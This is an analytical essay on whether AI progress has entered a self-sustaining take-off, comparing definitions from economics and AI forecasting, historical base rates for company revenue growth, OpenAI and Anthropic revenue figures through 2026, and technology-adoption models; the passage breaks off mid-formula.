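# Has AI Taken Off? Base Rates for Sustained Growth and the Evidence For and Against a Sudden Acceleration

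## What would count as a take-off?

A take-off in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period in which progress speeds up and then sustains itself because better AI systems help to build still better ones. Researchers argued for years about how fast a take-off would be, and since mid-2025 they have also argued about whether one has started. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Many forecasters were revising their timelines, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now expects very rapid progress very soon. Two months earlier, the futurist Naam (2026) had found no sign that an explosion was coming in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, although he too expected AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

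Both men expect fast progress, but they disagree about whether the pace will keep rising. That disagreement is easy to overlook when there are so many impressive numbers.

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given time. Its growth rate is the proportional increase over a period, such as 3x a year. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, and the term means little unless we specify the measure and the earlier period we are comparing against. Suppose a company's yearly revenue goes from $10 billion to $30 billion to $90 billion. Its growth accelerated in dollars added per year, from $20 billion to $60 billion, but its growth rate stayed at 3x a year.

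Growth rate is the sensible measure for revenue, users, computing power and a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, has no natural zero, so the sensible measure for it is points gained per year.

Four invented series, all starting at 10, show how much the shape of growth matters.

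| Series | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 2x, 1.5x, 1.33x, 1.25x, 1.2x |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 2x throughout |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96 | 2.5x, 2x, 1.5x, 1.2x, 1.07x |
| Superexponential | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 2x, 3x, 4x, 5x, 6x |

A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting out roughly exponential and flattening as it nears a ceiling. Superexponential growth is growth whose proportional rate rises over time. At period 2 the logistic series is at 50 and the exponential at 40, so anyone judging by level would wrongly expect the logistic series to stay ahead. The slowdown shows up sooner in the growth rates, since the logistic series has already slowed from 2.5x to 2x.

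This is why growth is drawn on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios span equal distances. The step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 160 to 320. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor *r* in every period, its value *x*(*t*) after *t* periods is its starting value *x*(0) times *r* to the power *t*. Taking logarithms gives log *x*(*t*) = log *x*(0) + *t* log *r*, a straight line with slope log *r*. The exponential series in the table climbs by about 0.30 per period in base-10 logarithms. On this scale, the superexponential series bends upward, and the linear and logistic ones bend downward. A straight line on a log scale, however steep, therefore means that the growth rate is not accelerating.

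Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward, or the reverse. On a logistic curve it lies at half the ceiling, which is 50 in the table, and the gains on either side of it are 15, 25, 25, 15 and 6. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at that point and slows afterward. A plain exponential has no inflection point. People who announce that AI has reached an inflection point usually mean something different, that growth is about to pick up.

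Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) gives the historical case for expecting a logistic curve. It argues that every real-world exponential eventually flattens, and that the open question is how many doublings remain. This is hard to tell from early data alone, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

### Where the word comes from

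Economic historians used the term "take-off" before AI researchers did. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) used it for the decade or two in which a society overcomes its old obstacles to growth, so that growth "becomes its normal condition". Investment might then rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. Owners of new industries put much of their profit into new plant, which needs workers, services and supplies, and this leads to expansion elsewhere. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783 and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century. He wrote that the beginning can usually be traced to a particular sharp stimulus, such as a political revolution (*The Take-Off*, a chapter Cambridge University Press put online in 2012).

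Rostow's take-off is a single acceleration from near stagnation to a steady rate of growth. Reinvestment works like compound interest in a savings account with a fixed rate, where growth feeds on itself but the growth rate stays the same. Rostow also thought that individual industries normally slow down, and that the whole economy keeps growing because new industries speed up as older ones level off. The encyclopedia entry *take-off point* records that his scheme influenced American aid policy and that dependency theorists, who blame much of poor countries' poverty on their dependence on rich ones, criticised it at length.

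The AI meaning of "take-off" has a separate origin in the computing pioneer I. J. Good's 1966 prediction of an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later defended a "hard take-off", or "foom", in which a single system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, expected gains to spread across many projects. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Hanson still argued that machine intelligence could shorten the economy's doubling time to months. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that AI self-improvement may already be under way, with humans still involved.

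In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He modelled the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter, explains optimization power as the effort going into the problem and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Once AI systems supply part of that effort, improving them can speed up further improvement.

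Bostrom measures take-off from the point at which AI reaches human level. On his definition, anyone who thinks present systems fall short of that level has to conclude that no take-off, fast or slow, has begun, regardless of growth trends.

Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that does not depend on defining human-level AI. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. In recent decades world output has typically grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow take-off would require growth of about 19% a year, some six times as fast.

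Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same ratio to the past. He looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the estimates for early dates are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not on his list, so it was slow by Christiano's test.

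This test can be misleading when applied to current data. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while barely affecting total output, and then affect it all at once. Economic statistics would then show a fast take-off even though the technology had improved slowly. The catalogue of definitions also includes a third outcome, "no takeoff", in which AI arrives but world growth never reaches such high rates.

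Bostrom and Christiano classified take-offs by speed. Their definitions don't help much in detecting a take-off in its first year or two, when output has not yet doubled and people still disagree about what human level means. Early detection requires a definition based on the rate of progress and its cause. Here, a take-off means a lasting acceleration caused by a feedback loop, in which progress leads to faster progress.

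### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that AI has taken off may be making any of three claims:

1. AI continues on a fast trend.
2. The trend has become steeper.
3. The steepening feeds itself.

If a laboratory makes its models twice as efficient every year, they will be 8 times as efficient after three years and 64 times as efficient after six. The improvement will surprise anyone who remembers the first year, but the growth rate will have stayed the same.

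Now suppose the laboratory triples its research staff after the third year, and the yearly gain rises from 2x to 3x. The line on a log chart becomes visibly steeper at that point, which is a trend break, but the extra staff caused it. Without more hiring, the gain stays at 3x or falls as the easy ideas run out. The acceleration is self-reinforcing only if the better models take over enough of the research to raise the yearly gain to 4x and then 5x with the same staff and budget.

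Feedback can also produce a real acceleration that doesn't last. Hanson described this pattern in a 2008 essay, which opens his book with Yudkowsky on their debate. Tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, and occasionally a set of them improves very fast under especially good conditions. Hanson wrote that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly.

Feedback can also operate without acceleration. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he doubts that it helps enough to speed up progress, because each further step may be harder than the last and better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. If he is right, evidence that AI systems do much of the work on their successors would not show that progress is accelerating.

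### The case that it has started

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the take-off view one of its plainest statements in June 2025, in a blog post that Fortune (2025) described as hotly debated on social media. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "the takeoff has started". He did not lay out his case as a formal argument, but it comes apart into these steps:

1. AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways and greatly raise the output of those who use them. Some scientists say that they are two or three times as productive as before.
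2. AI research is research too, so the same tools speed it up.
3. Faster AI research produces better tools, which speed up the research again. Altman called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, since no system was yet rewriting its own code without people.
4. Other loops run alongside. The economic value of AI pays for more data centres to run stronger models, and robots may before long build other robots.
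5. If all this lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will be very different.

From these he concluded that technological progress will keep accelerating. Step 1 is about the present and is measurable. Steps 2 and 3 hold only if the gains to individual scientists also speed up the whole field. Step 5 is conditional, as it is in Altman's own wording.

It is not entirely clear which of the three claims he meant. Near the end of the post, he wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve". That describes a plain exponential well, since the doubling series looks this way from any point while its growth rate stays at 2x. On that reading, the post describes a fast trend that continues. His sentence about progress that keeps accelerating can mean either that absolute gains get larger, as they do in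 a plain exponential, or that the growth rate rises.

### The case from base rates

Opponents of the take-off view tend to start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a paper for investors, gives the example of a company with $5 billion in sales that forecasts growth of 10% a year for five years. Before forming a view of the company's products, an investor asks what percentage of companies that size have managed such growth. The investor takes that percentage as the initial probability that the company will meet its forecast, then raises or lowers it as results come in.

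Fast growth becomes harder to sustain as the base gets larger. Mauboussin and Callahan note that a company with $1 billion in sales can double in a year much more easily than one with $100 billion. AI has already grown very fast and now starts from a high base, so even repeating its past growth rates would be unusual. Mauboussin and Callahan found no American public company since 1950 that, starting from a similar size, grew as fast as OpenAI forecast it would grow over five years.

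Whenever growth speeds up, it has also at least held steady, so speeding up can't be the more common of the two. A claim that the growth rate has risen therefore starts from a lower base rate than a claim that it has at least held steady, and needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. The base rate is lower still for a claim that the rise is also self-reinforcing.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a starting belief with new evidence, shows how much more evidence a rarer outcome requires. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 in 20 comparable cases at least keeps up its growth rate and 1 in 100 raises it. The starting odds are then 1 to 19 for keeping up and 1 to 99 for speeding up. Reaching even odds takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if growth is holding as if it is not, or 99 times as likely if growth is speeding up as if it is not. Evidence that strong exists in many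 fields, so a low base rate is a reason to ask for more data but cannot settle the matter by itself.

The choice of reference class leaves the most room for disagreement. In a follow-up to the investors' paper, Morgan Stanley stressed that base rates change over time and that past results don't make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable. It also noted that the decades since 1950 had plenty of disruptive innovations, which makes it harder to dismiss the record on the grounds that AI is new. But *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* observes that progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have underestimated later progress.

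The reference class also has to match what is being measured. How often large companies keep growing is directly relevant to forecasts of AI revenue, but much less relevant to whether AI models are improving faster than they were two years ago, because a model can improve quickly while its maker loses customers to a cheaper rival.

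## How often does a company keep growing fast once it is large?

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year that tripled it every year for three years would reach $1.35 trillion. It would have to add $100 billion in the first year, $300 billion in the second and $900 billion in the third. The total would be more than any company takes in today, since the largest have revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

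OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, and that of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was higher. According to a calculation by You and Bye, the two companies' combined revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year from its August level. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Growth has to slow before then, and the history of other companies gives some idea of when.

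### The record since 1950

Mauboussin and Callahan measured how fast the sales of American public companies grew over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. For comparison with OpenAI, they used companies that began a period with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. This gave them 18,897 observations from 2,229 companies, since a company can appear several times with different starting years. OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and, in the autumn of 2025, forecast $145 billion for 2029, which would be growth of 108% a year.

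Companies in the sample grew 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. A company with $3.7 billion in sales would reach $5.2 billion after five years at the average rate, and $8.3 billion at one standard deviation above it. OpenAI forecasts growth about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, and no company in the sample grew that fast.

Growth rates don't follow the bell-shaped normal curve, under which 9.5 standard deviations would be practically impossible. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that about one company in a thousand grew 55% to 60% a year, where a normal curve would put practically none. The count of zero is therefore better evidence than the 9.5. They mention two rules of thumb for the probability of an event that has never happened in *N* trials, 3/*N* and 1/(*N* + 2), and both give far less than 0.1% here. But the rules assume independent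 trials, and a company's five-year period from 1990 shares four years with its five-year period from 1991. Counting each company only once raises 3/*N* from 0.016% to 0.13%, which is still tiny.

OpenAI's sales then reached about $13 billion in 2025, so Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the test from that year, using the company's forecast of $200 billion for 2030. The required growth fell to 72.7% a year, but the starting size was now larger. None of the nearly 3,700 observations that started at $10 billion to $15 billion reached that rate, and neither did any of the more than 16,400 that started at $6.5 billion or above. OpenAI has since raised its forecast. In February, Ghaffary (2026) reported the new figure in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. Reaching $280 billion from the same $13 billion would require growth of about 85% a year.

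They ran the same check on the cloud business of the software company Oracle, which forecast growth from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years. Companies that started at $8 billion to $12 billion grew 5.7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Both numbers are lower than for the $2 billion to $5 billion group. Extreme growth is rarer among larger companies because they grow more slowly on average and their growth rates vary less.

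Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) responds to readers' questions about inflation, the choice of reference class and groundbreaking technologies. Accounting for inflation weakens the case for OpenAI's forecast. The original study sorted companies by size in 2024 dollars but did not adjust their growth rates for inflation, so the inflation of the 1970s made past growth look faster than it was, and still no company matched the forecast. Acquisitions also weaken the case, because most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. Morgan Stanley counted OpenAI's rapid recent growth in its favour, along with evidence that businesses built on intangible assets, such as software, can grow fast.

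### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 OpenAI was aiming to increase its annual revenue from $13 billion to about $100 billion in the three years from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found seven American companies in fifty years that went from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. The median growth rate among the seven was 1.3x a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did it in five years, or about 1.6x a year.

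The early part of OpenAI's rise looks less unusual. Epoch AI found four American companies that had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and the other three had yet to pass $40 billion.

Single years of very fast growth at this size are almost as rare. Among companies with revenue above $10 billion, the search found four cases of revenue more than doubling in a year. Two were Nvidia's, in consecutive years, starting from about $28 billion. The others were Gilead Sciences in 2014, with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere in 2022, when gas prices jumped. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the following two years.

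Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues, so it relied largely on asking AI models for examples and checking some of the answers by hand, and it may have missed cases. It found seven companies that made the climb, but it did not count how many reached $10 billion and then stopped. The search therefore shows the fastest speed on record, while the frequency has to come from Mauboussin and Callahan.

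### Does fast growth predict more fast growth?

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found no persistence in long-term earnings growth beyond chance across a broad cross-section of American stocks. This suggests that a company that has just grown very fast is no more likely to keep growing fast than the average company of its size.

Chance alone produces a fair number of long runs of above-median growth. Suppose that each year a coin toss decides whether a company grows faster than the median. Out of 1,000 companies, about 31 will beat the median five years running, and an investor who looks only at those 31 may think they are unusually good at growing. About half of them will fall short in the sixth year. Chan and colleagues also tried to forecast growth from many other variables, with little success, and found that stock analysts' forecasts of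 long-term growth were too optimistic.

This result applies only partly to AI companies. Earnings are profits, which vary more from year to year than sales do. Technology and pharmaceutical companies were also something of an exception, with unusually persistent growth in both sales and earnings. The result is a good reason not to assume that one spectacular year will lead to another, but it is weaker evidence about revenue than the Morgan Stanley counts.

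### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

AI companies usually publish run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI calculates its figure by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

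A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, an account of the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The historical base rates use full-year sales, so comparing a run rate with them makes a fast-growing company look about half a year ahead of where it is.

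| Year | OpenAI, run rate | Anthropic, actual revenue | Both together, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13.8x a year, March to December | $41 million | No figure |
| 2024 | 3x, to about $6 billion | 9.4x, to $386 million | 3.1x, to $6.5 billion |
| 2025 | Over 3x, to just above $20 billion | 11.9x, to $4.59 billion | 4.7x, to $30 billion |
| 2026 | About 2.4x in eleven months, to $50 billion | 13x the same nine months of 2025, at $33.24 billion | 3.5x by August, to $105 billion |

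The early OpenAI numbers come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which compared a model with a constant growth rate to one that let the rate change once. The second model fitted better, with growth slowing from 13.8x a year in 2023 (90% interval of 9.5x to 20x) to 3.2x a year from then until August 2025 (3.0x to 3.4x).

The two companies' combined growth did speed up, from 3.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 7.5x over the first months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Base rates would suggest a slowdown instead.

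Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew 132%, 144% and then 47% over the first three quarters of the year, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. That increase of $5.4 billion was smaller than the second quarter's increase of about $6.8 billion. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still multiply 4.7x in a year.

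OpenAI's slowdown was more abrupt. Hindustan Times reported that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. In early October, OpenAI had shown investors a projection of at least $70 billion by year-end, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). People familiar with the accounts largely blamed the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

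OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November, but two months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. In April, Semafor reported a run rate of about $25 billion, which on one calculation implied growth of only 19% for the whole of 2026. The run rate then doubled by the end of September. From April to the end of November, including those two flat months, OpenAI grew at roughly 3x a year, the same pace as in 2024.

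Whether OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grows faster in 2026 than in 2025 depends mostly on Anthropic's last quarter. To match 2025's growth of 4.7x, the two companies need a combined annual run rate of about $141 billion at the end of December. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic needs about $91 billion, a third more than its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

### Counting sales through partners

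These totals combine revenue counted in two different ways. Many customers buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic uses gross counting, which records the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense. Net counting leaves out the part the provider keeps. You and Bye write that OpenAI books only the cut it receives from the cloud provider, while Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI leaves these sales out of its main figure.

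How revenue is counted can change a reported run rate by billions of dollars. Press reports in September gave OpenAI a run rate of $70 billion. A few weeks later the company's own documents put it near $50 billion, and Asianet Newsable attributed the gap to investors who had tried to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. An estimate of $40 billion for August was restated the same way, and You and Bye used about that figure for OpenAI in their combined total. Reducing it by the same proportion as the September figure lowers the combined growth rate in 2026 from 7.5x a year to about 6x, which is still faster than in 2025.

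Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made $2.16 billion of its 2025 sales through the cloud companies and paid them about 16 cents in fees on each of those dollars. Deducting the fees lowers the year's revenue by about 8%. In the first half of 2026, payments to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Deducting that increase lowers revenue of $16.29 billion by about a sixth, which leaves nearly twelve times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier instead of fourteen times. Gross counting therefore explains very little of Anthropic's growth, although it matters a good deal when judging which company is larger.

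### Growth taken from a rival

Anthropic's growth rate overstates how fast demand for AI was rising, because the company spent 2025 and 2026 catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, which had been larger. If a bank moves a $100 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic grows and OpenAI shrinks, but the market stays the same size. Anthropic's run rate grew about 9x in 2025, while the two companies' combined run rate grew 4.7x. You and Bye prefer the combined figure because contracts moving between the two companies don't change it. Other specialised AI developers are too small to matter much here, since each was earning less than $1 billion a year at last count.

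The combined figure is also the right one for judging OpenAI's autumn results. Its revenue could have stalled because customers went to Anthropic or because the whole market cooled, and Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help to tell these apart. A price war could also have kept revenue flat while customers used more. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* notes that both companies have cut prices on some models.

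### Is this the right reference class?

Companies that went bankrupt or were sold before reporting five years of sales have no five-year growth rate, so they drop out of the historical record and growth looks more common than it was. Correcting for this survivorship bias would make the base rate for fast growth even lower. *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?* (Chen, 2017) found that the cash flows of growth stocks, which have high prices relative to their book value, do not grow substantially faster than those of cheaper stocks, and it listed survivorship among the explanations. The AI companies in the news are also survivors. An investor who had picked an AI developer at random in 2023 would probably own one that never reached $1 billion.

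The Morgan Stanley sample excludes private companies, which biases it in the opposite direction, making fast growth look rarer than it is. OpenAI is private, Anthropic was until November 2026, and young companies often grow fastest before they list their shares. But few private companies have had $10 billion in revenue, and the best-known case, ByteDance, suggests that including them would change little. ByteDance's revenue grew about 58% a year over the five years it took to climb to $100 billion. Only about one in a thousand companies in the Morgan Stanley sample grew that fast, even among much smaller ones, and that rate is still well below the 72.7% a year that OpenAI's forecast required.

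A harder objection is that ordinary companies are the wrong comparison if AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes work in most industries as electricity did. The sample does include the companies that sold computers, software and internet services, though it begins too late to cover railways and electrification. A technology can also transform the economy without making any single seller enormous, because competitors and customers take much of the gain. Company base rates are therefore a fair guide to whether OpenAI will meet its forecast, but a poor guide to how much the whole AI industry's revenue can grow.

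For the industry as a whole, a rough ceiling on revenue is more useful than a base rate. Epoch AI estimated one in 2025. About 20% of the world's $110 trillion in output comes from tasks that people can do remotely. If AI makes that work 10% more productive and sellers keep 10% of the gain, their revenue comes to about $220 billion a year. You and Bye quote an estimate that the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion by August 2026. All of the ceiling's inputs are guesses, and it rises as models improve. Still, it suggests that for revenue to triple again, AI would have to raise the productivity of remote work by much more than 10%, or sellers would have to keep a larger share of the gain.

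Anthropic's results are the best argument against relying too heavily on the historical record. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, which puts it in the group of companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales. If its quarterly revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026 until the end of 2030, it would take in about $68 billion a year. That would still be growth of 71% a year over the five years, more than almost any company of that starting size has managed since 1950. Anthropic's own forecast was also far too low. In late 2025 it was planning on $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and it took in more than twice that in the first nine months.

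OpenAI's forecast of $145 billion in sales in 2029 also looks much less extreme now. Reaching it from a run rate of $50 billion takes growth of about 1.5x a year. This is still faster than the 1.3x median of the seven companies that climbed from $10 billion to $100 billion, but it is no longer unprecedented. Growth of 3x a year from $50 billion would be, since no company in either search tripled from anywhere near that size, even for a single year.

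### What revenue can reveal about capability

Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but it is a poor measure of how fast the models are improving. By August 2026 customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models, and companies wouldn't spend that much just because the models scored well on benchmarks.

One reason is that sales grow as existing technology spreads. According to You and Bye, revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have barely started. Financial Express, citing Anthropic's filings, reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Better models surely caused some of this growth, but so did larger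 budgets and easier purchasing through the cloud companies.

Revenue can also jump when capability rises only a little. Suppose a model's success rate on a programming job rises by 10 percentage points every year, and companies will pay only once it passes 80%. Sales will stay near zero for years and then shoot up. You and Bye think something like this may have happened twice. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, passed $1 billion annualised in 2023 after ChatGPT came out, and slowed to 3x growth in 2024. The 2026 surge began around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, as AI systems that write software on their own became good enough for many companies to pay for. If this surge follows the pattern of 2023, growth will slow until models pass another such threshold. The drop in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 144% to 47% is consistent with the start of such a slowdown, but also with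 Anthropic merely having had two exceptional quarters.

A model can also improve without raising revenue. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September but did not change after GPT-6.2, although both were new flagship models. Free users add nothing to subscription revenue however good the model is, and competition can lead companies to pass an improvement on to customers as a lower price.

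Revenue plays a more direct part in a take-off through the loop Altman described, in which revenue pays for the data centres that stronger models need. The companies have promised to spend far more than they currently earn. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, or about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments of about $750 billion through the end of the decade equal fifteen years of revenue at its November rate. Some suppliers also depend on borrowed money. Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* reports that Anthropic told investors its contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never come if that financing became unavailable. The loop can weaken even while the models keep improving, if sales grow too slowly to pay for the computers already on order.

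## What can adoption figures show once most people use a technology?

A company's revenue can keep growing after everyone has become a customer, because each customer can spend more. The number of users is more firmly limited. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly 6 billion people were online, a difference of 2.3 doublings. If the number of users tripled every year, ChatGPT would have no one online left to add in about eighteen months, however good the models were by then.

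If half of all people use a technology, its number of users can at most double, and if 80% use it, the number can grow by at most a quarter. The growth rate of users therefore has to fall as a technology spreads, so a falling rate is weak evidence about the technology itself.

### How a technology spreads

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. These percentages come from a bell curve of adoption dates, which Rogers divided at the average and at whole standard deviations from it.

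Rogers also divided each adoption into stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, notes that most failures come in the last two stages, after the decision to adopt. A survey may count a firm that has bought AI software as an adopter even if its staff don't use it.

The simplest equation for the whole process is the logistic one. If *x* is the number of users and *K* the ceiling, then

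d*x*/d*t* = *r x* (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *r* is the growth rate at the start, when almost nobody uses the technology. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the proportional growth rate, *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), which falls in a straight line as the share rises. This rate is 90% of *r* when the share is a tenth of the ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling, and 10% at nine tenths.

The logistic equation needs some users to begin with, since zero users produce zero growth. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, fixed this in 1969 by separating two reasons for adopting. If *F* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, the Bass model is

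d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The innovation term *p* is the chance that a person adopts without regard to what others do, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The imitation term *qF* grows with the number of people who already use the product. Only the remaining 1 − *F* can still adopt. Starting from zero users, the solution is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

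With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year, values typical of consumer products, the curve looks like this:

| Year | Share who have adopted | Points added in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5% | 8.5 | No figure |
| 4 | 23.3% | 14.8 | 2.74x |
| 6 | 43.9% | 20.6 | 1.88x |
| 8 | 65.2% | 21.3 | 1.48x |
| 10 | 81.3% | 16.1 | 1.25x |
| 12 | 90.9% | 9.6 | 1.12x |

Adoption is fastest just after year 6, when the share is 46% and imitation accounts for most new users. By then, the proportional growth rate has been falling since the start.

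The Bass model counts first adoption, so a person who tries ChatGPT once and never returns still counts as an adopter but drops out of the count of weekly users. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) says such formal models are still rare for AI. It cites one study at an American university, where AI adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34.

### What happened after the halfway mark

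Adoption of electricity, computers, the internet and smartphones in the United States shows the same slowdown. The figures for electricity and computers are shares of households, from government statistics, while those for the internet and smartphones are shares of adults, from Pew Research Center polls.

| Technology | Early | Around half | Later | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
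| Electricity | 8% in 1907 | 53% in 1925 | 94% in 1950 | 11% | 2% |
| Home computer | 8% in 1984 | 51% in 2000 | 76% in 2011 | 12% | 4% |
| Internet | 14% in 1995 | 52% in 2000 | 93% in 2021 | 30% | 3% |
| Smartphone | 35% in 2011 | 56% in 2013 | 90% in 2023 | 26% | 5% |

All of these technologies kept improving after half the country had them. Internet connections became many times faster after 2000, and smartphones were far better in 2023 than in 2013, but the number of users doesn't measure those improvements.

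Use per person could also keep growing after adoption levels off. By 1950 almost every American home had electricity, and the average home used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year. By 1970 it used about 7,000, nearly four times as much, as people bought refrigerators, televisions and air conditioners.

### Finding the ceiling too early

A logistic curve looks almost exponential early on, so early data are of little use for estimating its ceiling. When the number of users reaches 2% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 98% of its starting value. If the ceiling were twice as high, the rate at that same number of users would be 99% of its starting value. Real user counts are much too rough to detect that difference.

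ChatGPT's own record makes a good test. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has announced. There were 300 million in December 2024, about 700 million in July 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026. Those dates are seven months apart, and three evenly spaced readings *a*, *b* and *c* are enough to fix the ceiling of a logistic curve:

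*K* = *b*(*ab* + *bc* − 2*ac*) / (*b*² − *ac*)

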